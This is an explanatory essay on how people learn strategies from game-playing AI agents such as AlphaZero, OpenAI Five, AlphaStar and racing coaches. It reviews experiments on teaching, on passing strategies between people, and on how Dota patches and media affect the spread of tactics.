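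This is probably because chess players could already learn from superhuman programs. Ordinary engines had passed the best humans in the mid-2000s, and neural networks added fewer than 30 rating points at first. In Go, the best programs went from far below professional strength to far above it. The study also left out the first ten moves of every game because elite players know them from theory, so it may have missed some of the improvement in openings, where Go players gained the most.

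In 2019 the world chess champion, Magnus Carlsen, called AlphaZero his hero and said he had become a very different player in style. He began to sacrifice pieces for long-term advantages and went 125 games without a loss. Yet his moves in 2018 and 2019 were slightly less accurate than in his peak years of 2012 and 2013. He may have been wrong about how much he had changed, but an accuracy score would also miss a real improvement if it came from sacrifices that an engine rates slightly lower but that win more games because human opponents struggle to answer them.

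The benefits may also differ between players. *AI, ageing and brain-work productivity* reports that the spread of AI in shogi, or Japanese chess, narrowed the performance gaps between professionals of the same age. It also suggests that AI led players to retire earlier.

### Why video games are harder to measure

In Go, placing a stone takes no physical skill, so a bad move is a bad decision. A StarCraft player who loses an army may have had the right plan and clicked half a second late. Anyone grading that player's decisions would have to separate them from the execution, and also allow for what the player could not see. In a team game, a good decision can also fail because teammates did not follow it.

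Novelty is also hard to define. Although two Go games can begin with the same nine moves, the first minute of mouse clicks is different in every Dota game, so researchers have to compare larger events, such as the time of a buyback or the number of workers a player has when expanding. They may miss tactics they didn't think to count.

KataGo can evaluate a Go position from 1950 as easily as a recent one. OpenAI Five could estimate its chance of winning at Dota only with the limited set of heroes and the game versions it had trained on. To grade ten years of professional Dota, researchers would need an agent that could evaluate play with every hero under every patch. StackRabbit can already grade play in Tetris.

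Grading each decision also makes small improvements much easier to detect. In the Korean Go data, the loss per move had a standard deviation of a little over five points. If moves were independent, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.278-point improvement with about 5,800 moves from each period, or around 116 games. Detecting it from wins and losses alone would take far more games, and a Dota patch would usually arrive before players had finished them.

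## Experiments that teach people a machine's strategy

Game records show that Go professionals improved after engines arrived, but they don't show exactly what the players studied or how well they understood it. In an experiment, researchers can choose who sees the machine's play and test people before and after. Researchers have taught chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, passed a program's strategy from person to person, and taught novices to drive or fly in simulators. Most learners improved, though researchers usually tested them right after the lesson. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment for a competitive video game like Dota 2 or StarCraft II.

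### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself, without human games. When it evaluates a position, each layer of its network turns the board into a long list of numbers. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched these lists for chess ideas that people might not know.

The researchers represented a concept as a set of weights. Multiplying each number in the network's description of a position by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. Suppose the network describes a position with only three numbers. A position on the line of play that AlphaZero prefers is (2, 5, 1), and one on a line it rejects is (3, 1, 1). The weights (0, 1, 0) give scores of 5 and 1, so the preferred position scores higher. The weights (−1, 1, 0) would also work, but the method selects the smallest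 weights that work, which usually leaves most of them at zero.

The real lists are far longer, and the same weights must separate the good line from the bad one at every step. Both lines come from AlphaZero's search, which explores many continuations before choosing a move. The weights therefore capture something that distinguishes the chosen plan from the rejected ones, without anyone having to name it first.

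This produces many candidates, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. One filter tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's moves in positions where the concept was strong, then trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. They kept the concept if the earlier version learned to choose the final version's moves. This is a sensible first test, but a network can go over the same examples many times, so a concept it can learn may still be too hard for a person.

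The second filter was for novelty. The researchers found the main patterns in the network's numbers for human games, and separately for AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept if they could reconstruct its weights better from the AlphaZero patterns than from the human ones. Such a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, though some strong players may already know it.

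### Four grandmasters

Four leading grandmasters then took a test in three phases. They first solved four puzzles for each concept without help. Next they studied four more positions, for which they saw AlphaZero's move and the continuation it had calculated. Finally they solved four new puzzles for each concept. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Three of the grandmasters worked on three concepts and the fourth on four, with these results:

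| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. But the first grandmaster gained five of the 11 extra correct answers, and the fourth gained only one. If players who had learned nothing were equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve by chance one time in 16.

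Without a control group, it is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. By the third phase they had more practice with this kind of puzzle, and they may have picked up a general pattern in AlphaZero's play, such as a tendency toward quiet moves, rather than the particular concepts. A second group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

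The study suggests that the best players can learn something from a handful of examples and apply it to positions they have not seen. But the grandmasters still missed more than half of the puzzles after studying, and a player in a tournament game has no hint that the position contains a special idea. The study did not measure whether the grandmasters used the concepts in their own games.

### A strategy passed through five generations

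Brinkmann and colleagues ran a network experiment with a control group and far more people, 1,155 in all. Participants could see only the links leading out of their current point. In ten moves, a player could score up to 2,650 points by accepting the three early losses, but at most 2,000 by avoiding losses. No player saw the same network twice as a new problem, so memorising a route did not help.

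The researchers formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half the groups, trained programs took three places in the first generation. Each player in later generations chose one of five players from the previous generation and studied that player's solutions to four networks. For each network, the learner watched an animation, repeated the moves, tried to solve the network alone, and then saw the two solutions compared. Participants knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. They also wrote down their strategy, but the researchers did not show these notes to the next generation.

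The first people to learn from the machines scored about 405 points more on average than people in the groups without machines. By the last generation, this advantage had fallen to about 229 points.

All 15 groups with machines still had the strategy in the second generation, and nine kept it through the next three handovers, which implies an 84% chance of the strategy surviving each handover. At that rate, about 18% of groups would still have it after ten handovers. A real community of players would probably do better, since it is much larger than eight people and can go back to recordings of the machine.

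Many participants understood the strategy without anyone explaining it. Before watching another player, 2.7% of learners in the groups with machines described deliberately accepting losses. Afterwards, 39.8% did, compared with 1.9% in the groups without machines. Practice alone had the opposite effect. Over their six practice rounds, players in the first generation became more inclined to avoid losses, which was the wrong strategy.

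### How hard the strategy was to teach

The researchers needed ten rounds of pilot studies to find a task in which people could learn the machine's strategy but rarely discovered it on their own. In the first version, participants could not repeat the strategy even after seeing it. The researchers then added a written description, and four out of ten people could carry out the strategy or describe it. In the next version, people repeatedly watched the strategy and tried it, but only two out of ten more or less learned it. Making the written description more prominent did not help.

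Simplifying the task worked better, but some people then found the strategy without help. The researchers hid the unexplored parts of the network and redesigned the rewards. They also removed networks on which the supposedly best strategy did worse than the short-sighted one, because these had confused people. In the last pilot, nine of 20 people imitated the strategy without error.

These pilots were too small to rank the teaching methods, and the task changed between them. But they show that a clear written instruction can fail when the strategy is hard to carry out. People struggled when they had to take a precise number of large losses, so the final version let them take a loss whenever one was available.

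The pilots also affect how to interpret the main result, because Brinkmann and colleagues deliberately built a task with a teachable strategy, just as Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn. Both studies show that people can learn some of what a machine discovers, but they provide little evidence of how much of an agent's play would be teachable without such selection.

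### When the gain disappeared

Some of the same researchers had run an earlier experiment in which people soon lost the machine's strategy. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution* describes it as the first controlled experiment on people learning socially from AI. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, 177 people took part in 1,600 chains of eight players. They could see the whole network but had only 15 seconds to choose eight moves, each worth between −100 and 140 points. In half of the chains, a program played second. The researchers had designed it to play about as well as a person but to accept large losses more readily.

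On networks where avoiding large losses was a mistake, the person directly after the program scored about 31 points more than people in chains without a program. The next person scored about 13 points more, which could have been chance, and people later in the chain showed no gain.

People copied about 17% fewer moves from the program than from a human whose solution had scored equally well. They did not know which solutions came from the program, so they were not reacting to the idea of a machine. In chains without a program, they also copied less from solutions with many large losses. They seem to have disliked the strategy itself, even though they could see its score.

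Several differences in the later experiment may have helped the strategy survive. Learners could choose the best of five players, they practised copying, and one simple rule worked on every network. The best strategy also had a large and obvious advantage. The two experiments cannot show which of these differences mattered most.

A player who tries OpenAI Five's early buybacks or AlphaStar's extra workers sees the tactic's drawback immediately but has no reliable measure of how well the overall strategy works. These experiments suggest that many players would therefore give up early.

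### Watching a racing agent

Demonstration without explanation worked less well in a racing simulator. Kaufman, Costa and Kimani (2024), in *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving on driving performance*, tested 41 licensed drivers with no racing experience on a simulated version of Thunderhill Raceway in California. They drove before and after watching an agent, trained by reinforcement learning, drive four laps. During the two middle laps, which were slower, three of the four groups also received explanations:

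| What the group received | People | Distance from the agent's racing line | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10 | Increased | Comparison group |
| Spoken directions | 10 | Improved by 0.3 metres relative to the first group | Top speed rose 9 mph less than in the first group |
| Spoken directions and reasons | 11 | No clear difference from the first group | No clear difference |
| A line drawn on the track and spoken reasons | 10 | Improved by 0.3 metres relative to the first group | No clear difference |

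A direction might be "move to the left edge of the track," with the reason that this widens the next turn and preserves momentum. People who heard only directions followed the line better but gained less speed, perhaps because they were concentrating on their position. Those who heard both directions and reasons often felt overwhelmed. Showing the line and explaining the reasons aloud worked best. With about ten people in each group and several measurements, this ranking could easily change in a larger study.

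The group without explanations had seen the whole lap, but one participant said it was "hard to know what the important parts are". A lap is a continuous stream of steering, braking and acceleration, whereas a demonstration in the network task consisted of ten separate moves, and the learner could see the points gained or lost on each. A full game of Dota 2 or StarCraft II would be even harder to learn from by watching.

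Experts may need less explanation than novices because they already know what to look for. Emily Jones worked out from Gran Turismo Sophy's ghost that she was braking too late, and the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves without a description of the concept behind them. But none of these experiments compared experts with novices, so this is only a plausible interpretation.

The explanations also came from the researchers, not the agent. The researchers based them on the teaching of four human racing experts, who understood why the line worked. This approach would be difficult to use for a tactic that the experts don't understand.

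Lap times fell by an average of 13.8 seconds across all four groups. Much of this may have come from getting used to the car and the track, because every group watched the agent and no group simply practised for comparison. Although 85% of participants agreed that the coach had helped to improve their driving, on average they came no closer to its racing line, the main skill it aimed to teach. This is a reason for caution about similar statements from players who have raced or fought an agent.

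### Help that the learner has to give up

An agent can also teach by taking over some of the controls. In one common method, the executed command is

*a* = λ*a*\* + (1 − λ)*a*ᴸ,

where *a*\* is the agent's command, *a*ᴸ is the learner's, and λ is the amount of help. If the agent steers 10 degrees to the left, the learner steers straight ahead and λ is 0.7, the vehicle steers 7 degrees to the left. The learner has a better lap, but may not learn how to manage without the agent.

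Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, tried to avoid this by rewarding a coach for the learner's progress instead of for fast laps. They trained it on simulated learners, whose skill could improve after either success or failure. The coach gave beginners more help than it gave better pilots, and changed the amount sharply near the gates where people tend to crash.

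The researchers then tested 33 people on a simulated racing drone. Each flew two laps alone, 15 laps with one of three coaches, and two more laps alone:

| Coach | Average reduction in lap time | Average reduction in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted its help to the learner | 27.9% | 3.52 |
| Reduced its help on a fixed schedule | 11.3% (could be chance) | 2.00 |
| Intervened as little as possible to keep the drone safe and on course | 6.2% (could be chance) | 1.11 (could be chance) |

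Learners with the adaptive coach had the best results and were the only group to improve clearly on both measures. But each group had only 11 people, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. No group practised without a coach, so 15 laps alone might have helped as much as some of the coaching. All three coaches used the same spoken instructions and visual cues, so any real difference between them more likely came from how they shared control.

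The researchers also made their expert agent easier to follow by training it to avoid excessive speed, tilt and turning that a novice could not copy. OpenAI and DeepMind limited their agents' reactions or actions partly for fairness, but they did not design the agents to teach. An agent designed to teach may need to play less well than it could.

*Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025) applies shared control to novices on another simulated track at Thunderhill. Wang and colleagues describe a system that uses the agent's help to identify which part of the skill a learner is ready to practise next. This could be useful in a complicated game, where a beginner may need to learn a simpler habit before they can use an advanced tactic.

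The drone pilots kept their gains when the coach stopped helping, but they took the final test directly after training. The driving study took about an hour. In the experiment with five generations, half of the participants finished in less than 14 minutes. The strategy lasted there because new people kept learning it, so nobody had to remember it for long. None of these studies retested the same people weeks later, so how long an individual would keep using a machine's strategy remains unknown.

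### Few experiments with video games

Researchers have tried other teaching methods in simple games made for experiments. *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used a kitchen game inspired by *Overcooked*. The player assigns tasks to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, and tries to finish in as few steps as possible. In a harder version, the chef is missing. An algorithm compared good play with what people usually did and produced a short written tip, which improved players' results in randomised experiments. Such a tip tells players what to change, so they don't have to find the important moment in a long recording.

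*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) combined demonstrations with tests and feedback in two small games about delivery and skateboarding. It measured how well people could predict what the agent would do in new situations. Prediction is a good test of understanding, but a StarCraft player might correctly predict every movement of AlphaStar's Stalkers and still be unable to carry out those movements.

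Neither game has a human opponent, and the driving and drone studies did not test people in races against others. No published controlled study seems to have taught players of Dota 2, StarCraft II, Rocket League or Melee an agent's tactic and then measured how they played against people. Most of the coaches interviewed for *Understanding Game Coaching on Gig Platforms* (2026) doubted that AI could replace them, partly because games change so often. Only a few had used AI coaching tools.

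Such a study would be feasible but large. Suppose a tactic raises a StarCraft player's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 1,560 games from players who had learned the tactic and as many from a control group. Eighty players in each group could provide that many by playing 20 games each. Comparing demonstration with explanation would take a third group. It would probably also take more games, because the difference between two ways of teaching is likely smaller than the effect of teaching at all.

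A cheaper study could count how often players used the tactic in suitable situations, much as the chess study counted matching moves. Testing them on the day of the lesson and again a month later would show whether they had learned the tactic and kept using it. The study would also need the results of their games to show whether the tactic was worth learning, and a patch during that month might make it more or less useful.

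## How tactics spread: practice, streams, replays and patches

Few people get to play against a strong agent, so most players who adopt one of its tactics learn it from other people. In the experiment with five generations, each learner watched complete solutions and practised them. A Dota or StarCraft player is more likely to see a recording, hear a commentator mention the tactic, or lose to someone who already uses it. The player may also have only a few months to learn it before a patch changes the game.

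### What each route carries

A replay gives the most exact record of a match because the game can rebuild the whole match from the file. Cook, Summerville and Colton note in *Off The Beaten Lane* (2017) that replay data for any Dota 2 match, including professional matches, are public. The data include the heroes' movements and the position of every observer ward, an item that reveals part of the map. Professional teams study where particular players put their wards so they can predict where the next ones will be.

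A player watching a replay of OpenAI Five could note the level and gold of each hero it bought back. The replay would not show why it bought a hero back, or whether it would still have done so with 200 less gold. To find out, the player would need to see many similar situations or have access to the agent itself.

Commentators on a live broadcast can suggest reasons for what players do, but the broadcast leaves out most of the match. Ten heroes act in different parts of the map, and an observer decides where to point the camera. Cook and colleagues note that while commentators describe one event in a fight, several others happen. While the teams choose their heroes, commentators have more time, so they explain those choices better than the fighting.

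Highlight videos are even more selective. Cook and colleagues suggest finding a match's best moments through bursts of emotes, the small pictures that viewers post in the chat. This method would easily find AlphaStar's Stalkers jumping out of danger, but probably not AlphaStar building a seventeenth worker. Highlight videos may therefore be least likely to show the tactics that are easiest for people to carry out.

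The routes have different strengths, though the following comparison rests on how each one works and not on measurements:

| Route | Carries well | Carries badly |
|---|---|---|
| Practice match between teams | Timing, and what it is like to face the tactic | The reason for it, unless the teams talk afterwards |
| Replay | Positions, purchases and build orders (the order in which a player makes units and buildings) | Reasons, and what teammates said to each other |
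| Broadcast | Choice of heroes, large fights | Quiet decisions, anything off camera |
| A player's own stream | The player's reasoning at the time | What the opponents knew and intended |
| Video guide | A build order or a simple rule | When to break the rule |
| Coach | Corrections of one person's mistakes | Tactics the coach does not understand |
| Ranked play | Repeated exposure to a popular tactic | Where the tactic came from, and whether it beats organised teams |

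A guide could teach AlphaStar's tactic of building extra workers in one sentence: build 24 Probes before the second Nexus. It could describe the duel bot's cancelled razes just as briefly, but players would need a lot of practice to time them. A short rule can also omit something the tactic depends on. "Buy back early" leaves out that OpenAI Five split gold evenly among its five heroes, which made all of them worth reviving.

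No tactic seems to be publicly documented all the way from a video-game agent to regular human use. The record for the extra workers is the most complete. It includes a broadcast in January 2019 and forum discussions up to the end of 2020, but no match in which a named player used the tactic against a person and said where it came from.

### Reasons to hide a tactic and reasons to show it

A professional team can gain by keeping a discovery to itself until an important tournament. Suppose a team has to win five best-of-three series to become champion and is exactly as good as each opponent. Its chance of winning the title is about 3.1%. It then finds a tactic that raises its chance in a single game to 60% against an opponent who has not prepared for it. With a chance *p* of winning each game, the chance of winning a best-of-three series is

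*p*²(3 − 2*p*),

which gives 65% when *p* is 0.6. The team's chance of winning the title depends on when its opponents learn to counter the tactic:

| When opponents find a counter | Chance of the title |
|---|---|
| Before the tournament | 3.1% |
| After the first series in which the team uses it | 4.1% |
| Not until the tournament is over | 11.4% |

A team that showed the tactic in a minor match a month earlier could lose this whole advantage, because opponents look for such things. According to Cook and colleagues, professionals often bring "drafting bibles" to tournaments, with pages of notes on enemy strategies, their own plans for choosing heroes, and which heroes work well together or against each other.

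But a team that hides a tactic has trouble testing it. Cook and colleagues say that the data on one team may include only a few dozen matches. A team can estimate its win rate from 36 games only to within about 16 percentage points, which is too imprecise to confirm a ten-point gain. Practice matches would provide more games, but the team may face its practice partners at the tournament. A strong agent could help because the team could play hundreds of games against it without showing the tactic to a rival.

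Alliance and SG Esports played OpenAI Five privately in early 2019, before its public match against OG in April. If either team had learned something from the newer version, it would have had good reason not to say so. These private games also complicate any comparison of human play before and after the OG match. If Alliance used a tactic in March, that would look like evidence that human players already knew it, even if Alliance had learned it from OpenAI Five.

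Streamers have the opposite incentive, since a surprising tactic attracts viewers whether or not it is sound. They can show it the day they find it, against ranked opponents who have had no chance to prepare. The public may therefore hear about little-tested tactics first, while teams keep their carefully tested ones for tournaments. Professionals who stream their practice have to weigh both incentives. Some of those who trained against OpenAI's duel bot did so on live streams, where rivals could watch.

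Once a team uses a tactic it has kept secret in an official Dota match, anyone can study the replay. Secrecy can therefore delay adoption for months and then make it look sudden. A researcher might credit the tournament for the tactic's spread, even if a team had learned it from an AI agent long before.

### How much players change after a patch

Zhang and Keegan (2022) measured how much ordinary Dota 2 play changes when the developer alters the rules. In *Characterizing disruptions in online gaming behavior following software patches*, they examined 532 million matches played within 30 days of 11 major patches between May 2013 and June 2016. They counted how often players picked each hero on each day, then compared each day's picks with those 30 days after the patch, when they expected players to have settled on new strategies.

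The comparison uses cosine similarity, which treats each day's picks as a list of numbers. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance:

distance = 1 − Σ *a*ⱼ*b*ⱼ / (√Σ *a*ⱼ² · √Σ *b*ⱼ²)

Here *a*ⱼ is the number of times players picked hero *j* on one day, and *b*ⱼ is the number on the other. If the proportions are the same on both days, the distance is 0. Suppose a game has only three heroes, and their shares change from 50, 30 and 20% to 40, 40 and 20%. The distance is about 0.027. These are the distances from the eventual picks for six of the patches:

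| Patch | Date | Day before the patch | Day after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.80 | January 2014 | 0.020 | 0.187 |
| 6.82 | September 2014 | 0.019 | 0.076 |
| 6.85 | September 2015 | 0.055 | 0.028 |
| 6.86 | December 2015 | 0.045 | 0.110 |
| 6.87 | April 2016 | 0.185 | 0.180 |
| 6.88 | June 2016 | 0.011 | 0.009 |

After patches 6.80, 6.82 and 6.86, players' hero choices a month later were closer to those from the day before the patch than to those from the day after. Zhang and Keegan think players tried many new strategies and soon dropped most of them. New timing rules for choosing heroes may have caused part of the large change after 6.80.

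Someone who counted a tactic in the week after an AI match could similarly mistake a brief fashion for lasting adoption. Waiting longer helps, but a new patch may change the game in the meantime. The major patches in this study came 111 days apart on average, but the last two were 48 days apart, so the month after one overlapped with the month before the other. Valve also released smaller updates in between.

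If researchers could predict from a patch's size how much it would change play, they could subtract that amount and see whether any change remained that AI might have caused. Zhang and Keegan tried to measure a patch's size by counting its changes and weighting each kind by how much players said it mattered. Changes to heroes received the most weight. Larger patches tended to go with larger changes in picks, but none of the four relationships was statistically significant at the 5% level. The strongest had a correlation of 0.54 and a *p*-value of 0.083. The study covered only eleven patches, which is too few for a reliable prediction.

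A patch can indirectly affect heroes it leaves alone, so those heroes are not a clean control group either. Cook and colleagues describe how a better item can make one hero stronger, so that more players pick that hero, which makes a second hero more valuable as a counter. Such effects can take weeks to appear. Zhang and Keegan also report that unpatched heroes changed in popularity, but their examples are unclear because they say in one place that patch 6.86 improved Zeus and Sniper and in another that it left them unchanged.

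Players' hero choices had also been growing more alike before any strong Dota agent existed. Zhang and Keegan measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if players pick every hero equally often and approaches 1 if a few heroes get nearly all the picks. It rose from 0.27 just before the May 2013 patch to 0.42 just before the June 2016 patch. OpenAI's duel bot appeared more than a year later. As in Go, a researcher who found players converging on fewer choices after an AI match would first have to check whether the trend began before the match.

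### When players are willing to experiment

A patch can make a tactic useless, but it can also make players more open to a new one. Zhang and Keegan surveyed 449 Dota players about how they choose heroes. Only 14% said they normally pick the hero they feel is strongest in the current patch, but 44% said they do so after a new patch. The share who look for the best counter to the other team fell from 34% to 19%. About 78% agreed that they experiment with heroes the patch has changed.

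An agent's tactic might therefore spread more easily just after a patch, when players expect to lose some games while they learn. The survey probably overstates how many ordinary players experiment. The researchers recruited people through Reddit, Twitter and Discord, and 89% of them had played for more than 1,000 hours. Such players are likely to follow news about the game. The match data also combine all skill levels, so they are of little use for studying professionals.

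Players may be willing to try a tactic that they can't execute well. After patch 6.86, the hero that gained the most popularity was Arc Warden, a new hero who requires the player to control several units at once. A popular Reddit comment predicted a "terrible reign" of players controlling him badly. Players who copied AlphaStar's use of Stalkers would also struggle to control several units at once, and a count of early attempts would include many players who soon gave up.

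The announcement of patch 6.86 drew about 1,200 comments on Reddit, and the announcement of 6.88, the smallest patch in the study, drew about 2,900. In one comment on 6.88, a player suggested that a small improvement might make the hero Pugna more useful as a support. The comment is dated, so a researcher could check whether players followed the suggestion. Zhang and Keegan did not trace ideas this way, and they leave the influence of forums, streams and tournaments to later research.

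Each match record in their data includes the players' IDs, so OpenAI could have followed the people who played in its public Arena in April 2019 and compared their later matches with those of similar players who had not taken part. Both groups would have played on the same patches. People who chose to play the agent were probably more curious than average, so the comparison would also need their matches from before the event. If the Arena players then bought back earlier than the others, the Arena would be a plausible cause.

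Other games change just as often. Games of Legends' *Picks of the week* (2026) lists 150 professional matches of League of Legends, a five-against-five game similar to Dota 2, for the week from 28 September 2026. Teams played 139 of them on version 16.18 and 11 on version 16.17. Anyone counting how often teams use a tactic has to sort matches by version as well as date.

The developer also has its own aims for the metagame. Iida (2026), in *恒例の“皇帝”は不在も* ("Without the usual emperor"), reports that one of the people who balance League of Legends described the metagame at that year's world championship as flexible, with teams able to show their strengths. If an agent found a tactic that beat everything else, a developer that wants such a metagame would have good reason to weaken it.

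### Which agents players can still use

In late 2026, the agents behind the most famous video-game matches are not the ones that players can practise with:

| Game | Program | Access for players |
|---|---|---|
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five | Four days in April 2019 |
| StarCraft II | AlphaStar | Anonymous ranked games in 2019 |
| Gran Turismo 7 | Gran Turismo Sophy | Permanent opponent since November 2023 |
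| Rocket League | Nexto and Ripple | Private matches for Nexto, a plugin for Ripple |
| Tetris | StackRabbit | Free review of positions |
| Go | KataGo and Leela Zero | Free programs to run at home |

Releasing OpenAI Five now would help players less than it would have in 2019. It learned 17 heroes under that year's rules, and many of its habits might fail in the current game. Someone would have to keep training it after each important patch. Go engines don't need this maintenance, and NES Tetris has not changed since 1989. Sony can keep its agent up to date because it also owns the game.

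On 25 November 2025 Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, a model planned by his company xAI, play the best human League of Legends team in 2026, a match that might have given players something to study. According to Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025), the model would see the game only through a camera, react and click no faster than an average person, and learn the game by reading and experimenting.

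The Korean team T1, which had won the world championship three years in a row, quickly accepted. PCGamesN's *Elon Musk wants Grok AI to challenge League of Legends' best esports* reports that Marc Merrill, co-founder of the game's developer, Riot Games, replied "let's discuss". T1's best-known player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, also responded positively at a press conference on 18 December, according to Financial News. At the time, xAI planned to present Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026.

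Outlook Respawn's *Musk Pulled Engineers Off Projects to Fix Grok's Gaming Knowledge* relays a Business Insider report that one of the company's "war rooms" in late 2025 was trying to get Grok to Challenger, the highest rank in League of Legends. Neither the report's summary nor the public exchange gives a result.

The match does not seem to have taken place by early December 2026, so players have no games from it to learn from. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) shows that on 12 August the company, by then called SpaceXAI, was still releasing a model earlier than Grok 5 as its flagship. CometAPI, which sells access to AI models, gave the end of the year as the latest target for Grok 5.

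The proposed conditions would make Grok 5's tactics easier to copy, because a team could not dismiss them as the result of superhuman speed or a view of the whole map. It would be harder to tell which tactics were new, because a model that has read players' guides may use ideas from them. If Grok 5 beat T1 with an unusual plan, a single exhibition would not be enough to show whether the plan was sound or had only surprised the team. Practice games and replays would help T1 find out.

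### AI that analyses human teams

Professional teams have found other uses for AI. The software that SAP develops with Team Liquid looks for patterns in what human players did and said. Liu gives the example of a team fight that breaks out between the tenth and twelfth minutes. The software analyses the headset recordings for how the players communicated and felt, and the analysts compare this with the result of the fight. Former Dota professional Ludwig "Zai" Wåhlberg says that players under sudden pressure sometimes say things that are meaningless or wrong.

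A coach can act on such a finding without learning a new tactic. If the team lost because two players misunderstood a call, the plan may have been fine. Copying an agent like OpenAI Five doesn't offer this advantage. Copies of one network controlled its five heroes and never had to talk, so players can't learn from its games how five people should share information in a fight.

Team Liquid's draft bot, which helps evaluate which heroes to pick and ban, comes closer to recommending tactics. A draft bot that relies on past matches can find a good combination that opponents have overlooked. It has little basis for judging a combination that nobody has played, whereas an agent that learns through self-play can try one thousands of times.

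Patches also make some of this software's data out of date. Team Liquid's dashboard contains more than five billion data points from over 190,000 official matches. But Cook and colleagues estimated in 2017 that even towards the end of a patch cycle, analysts might have only a few thousand professional Dota matches from the current version. A coach can still learn about a player's habits from older matches, but they are a poor guide to the strength of a hero the developer has since changed.

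It is hard to say how much the software helps Team Liquid win. The club won The International in 2024 and reached the last eight in 2026. SAP's Thomas Esser links the club's competitiveness to its investment in technology, which he estimates is 1 to 2% higher than that of similarly strong rivals. But SAP makes the tools, and the club's excellent players could also explain its results. A better test would compare the team's fights before and after a specific change, such as the English training for its Korean players, with those of a team that had no such training.

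Cook and colleagues proposed a program that would replay old Dota matches under the rules of a new patch. If a hero who had originally died now survived, simple agents would take over and play on from there. This could give a team an idea of what the patch had changed before many people had played it. Cook and colleagues expected the method to reveal only surface effects, such as whether an item had become more useful. Finding a new strategy for the whole game would take much stronger agents that had learned the new rules.
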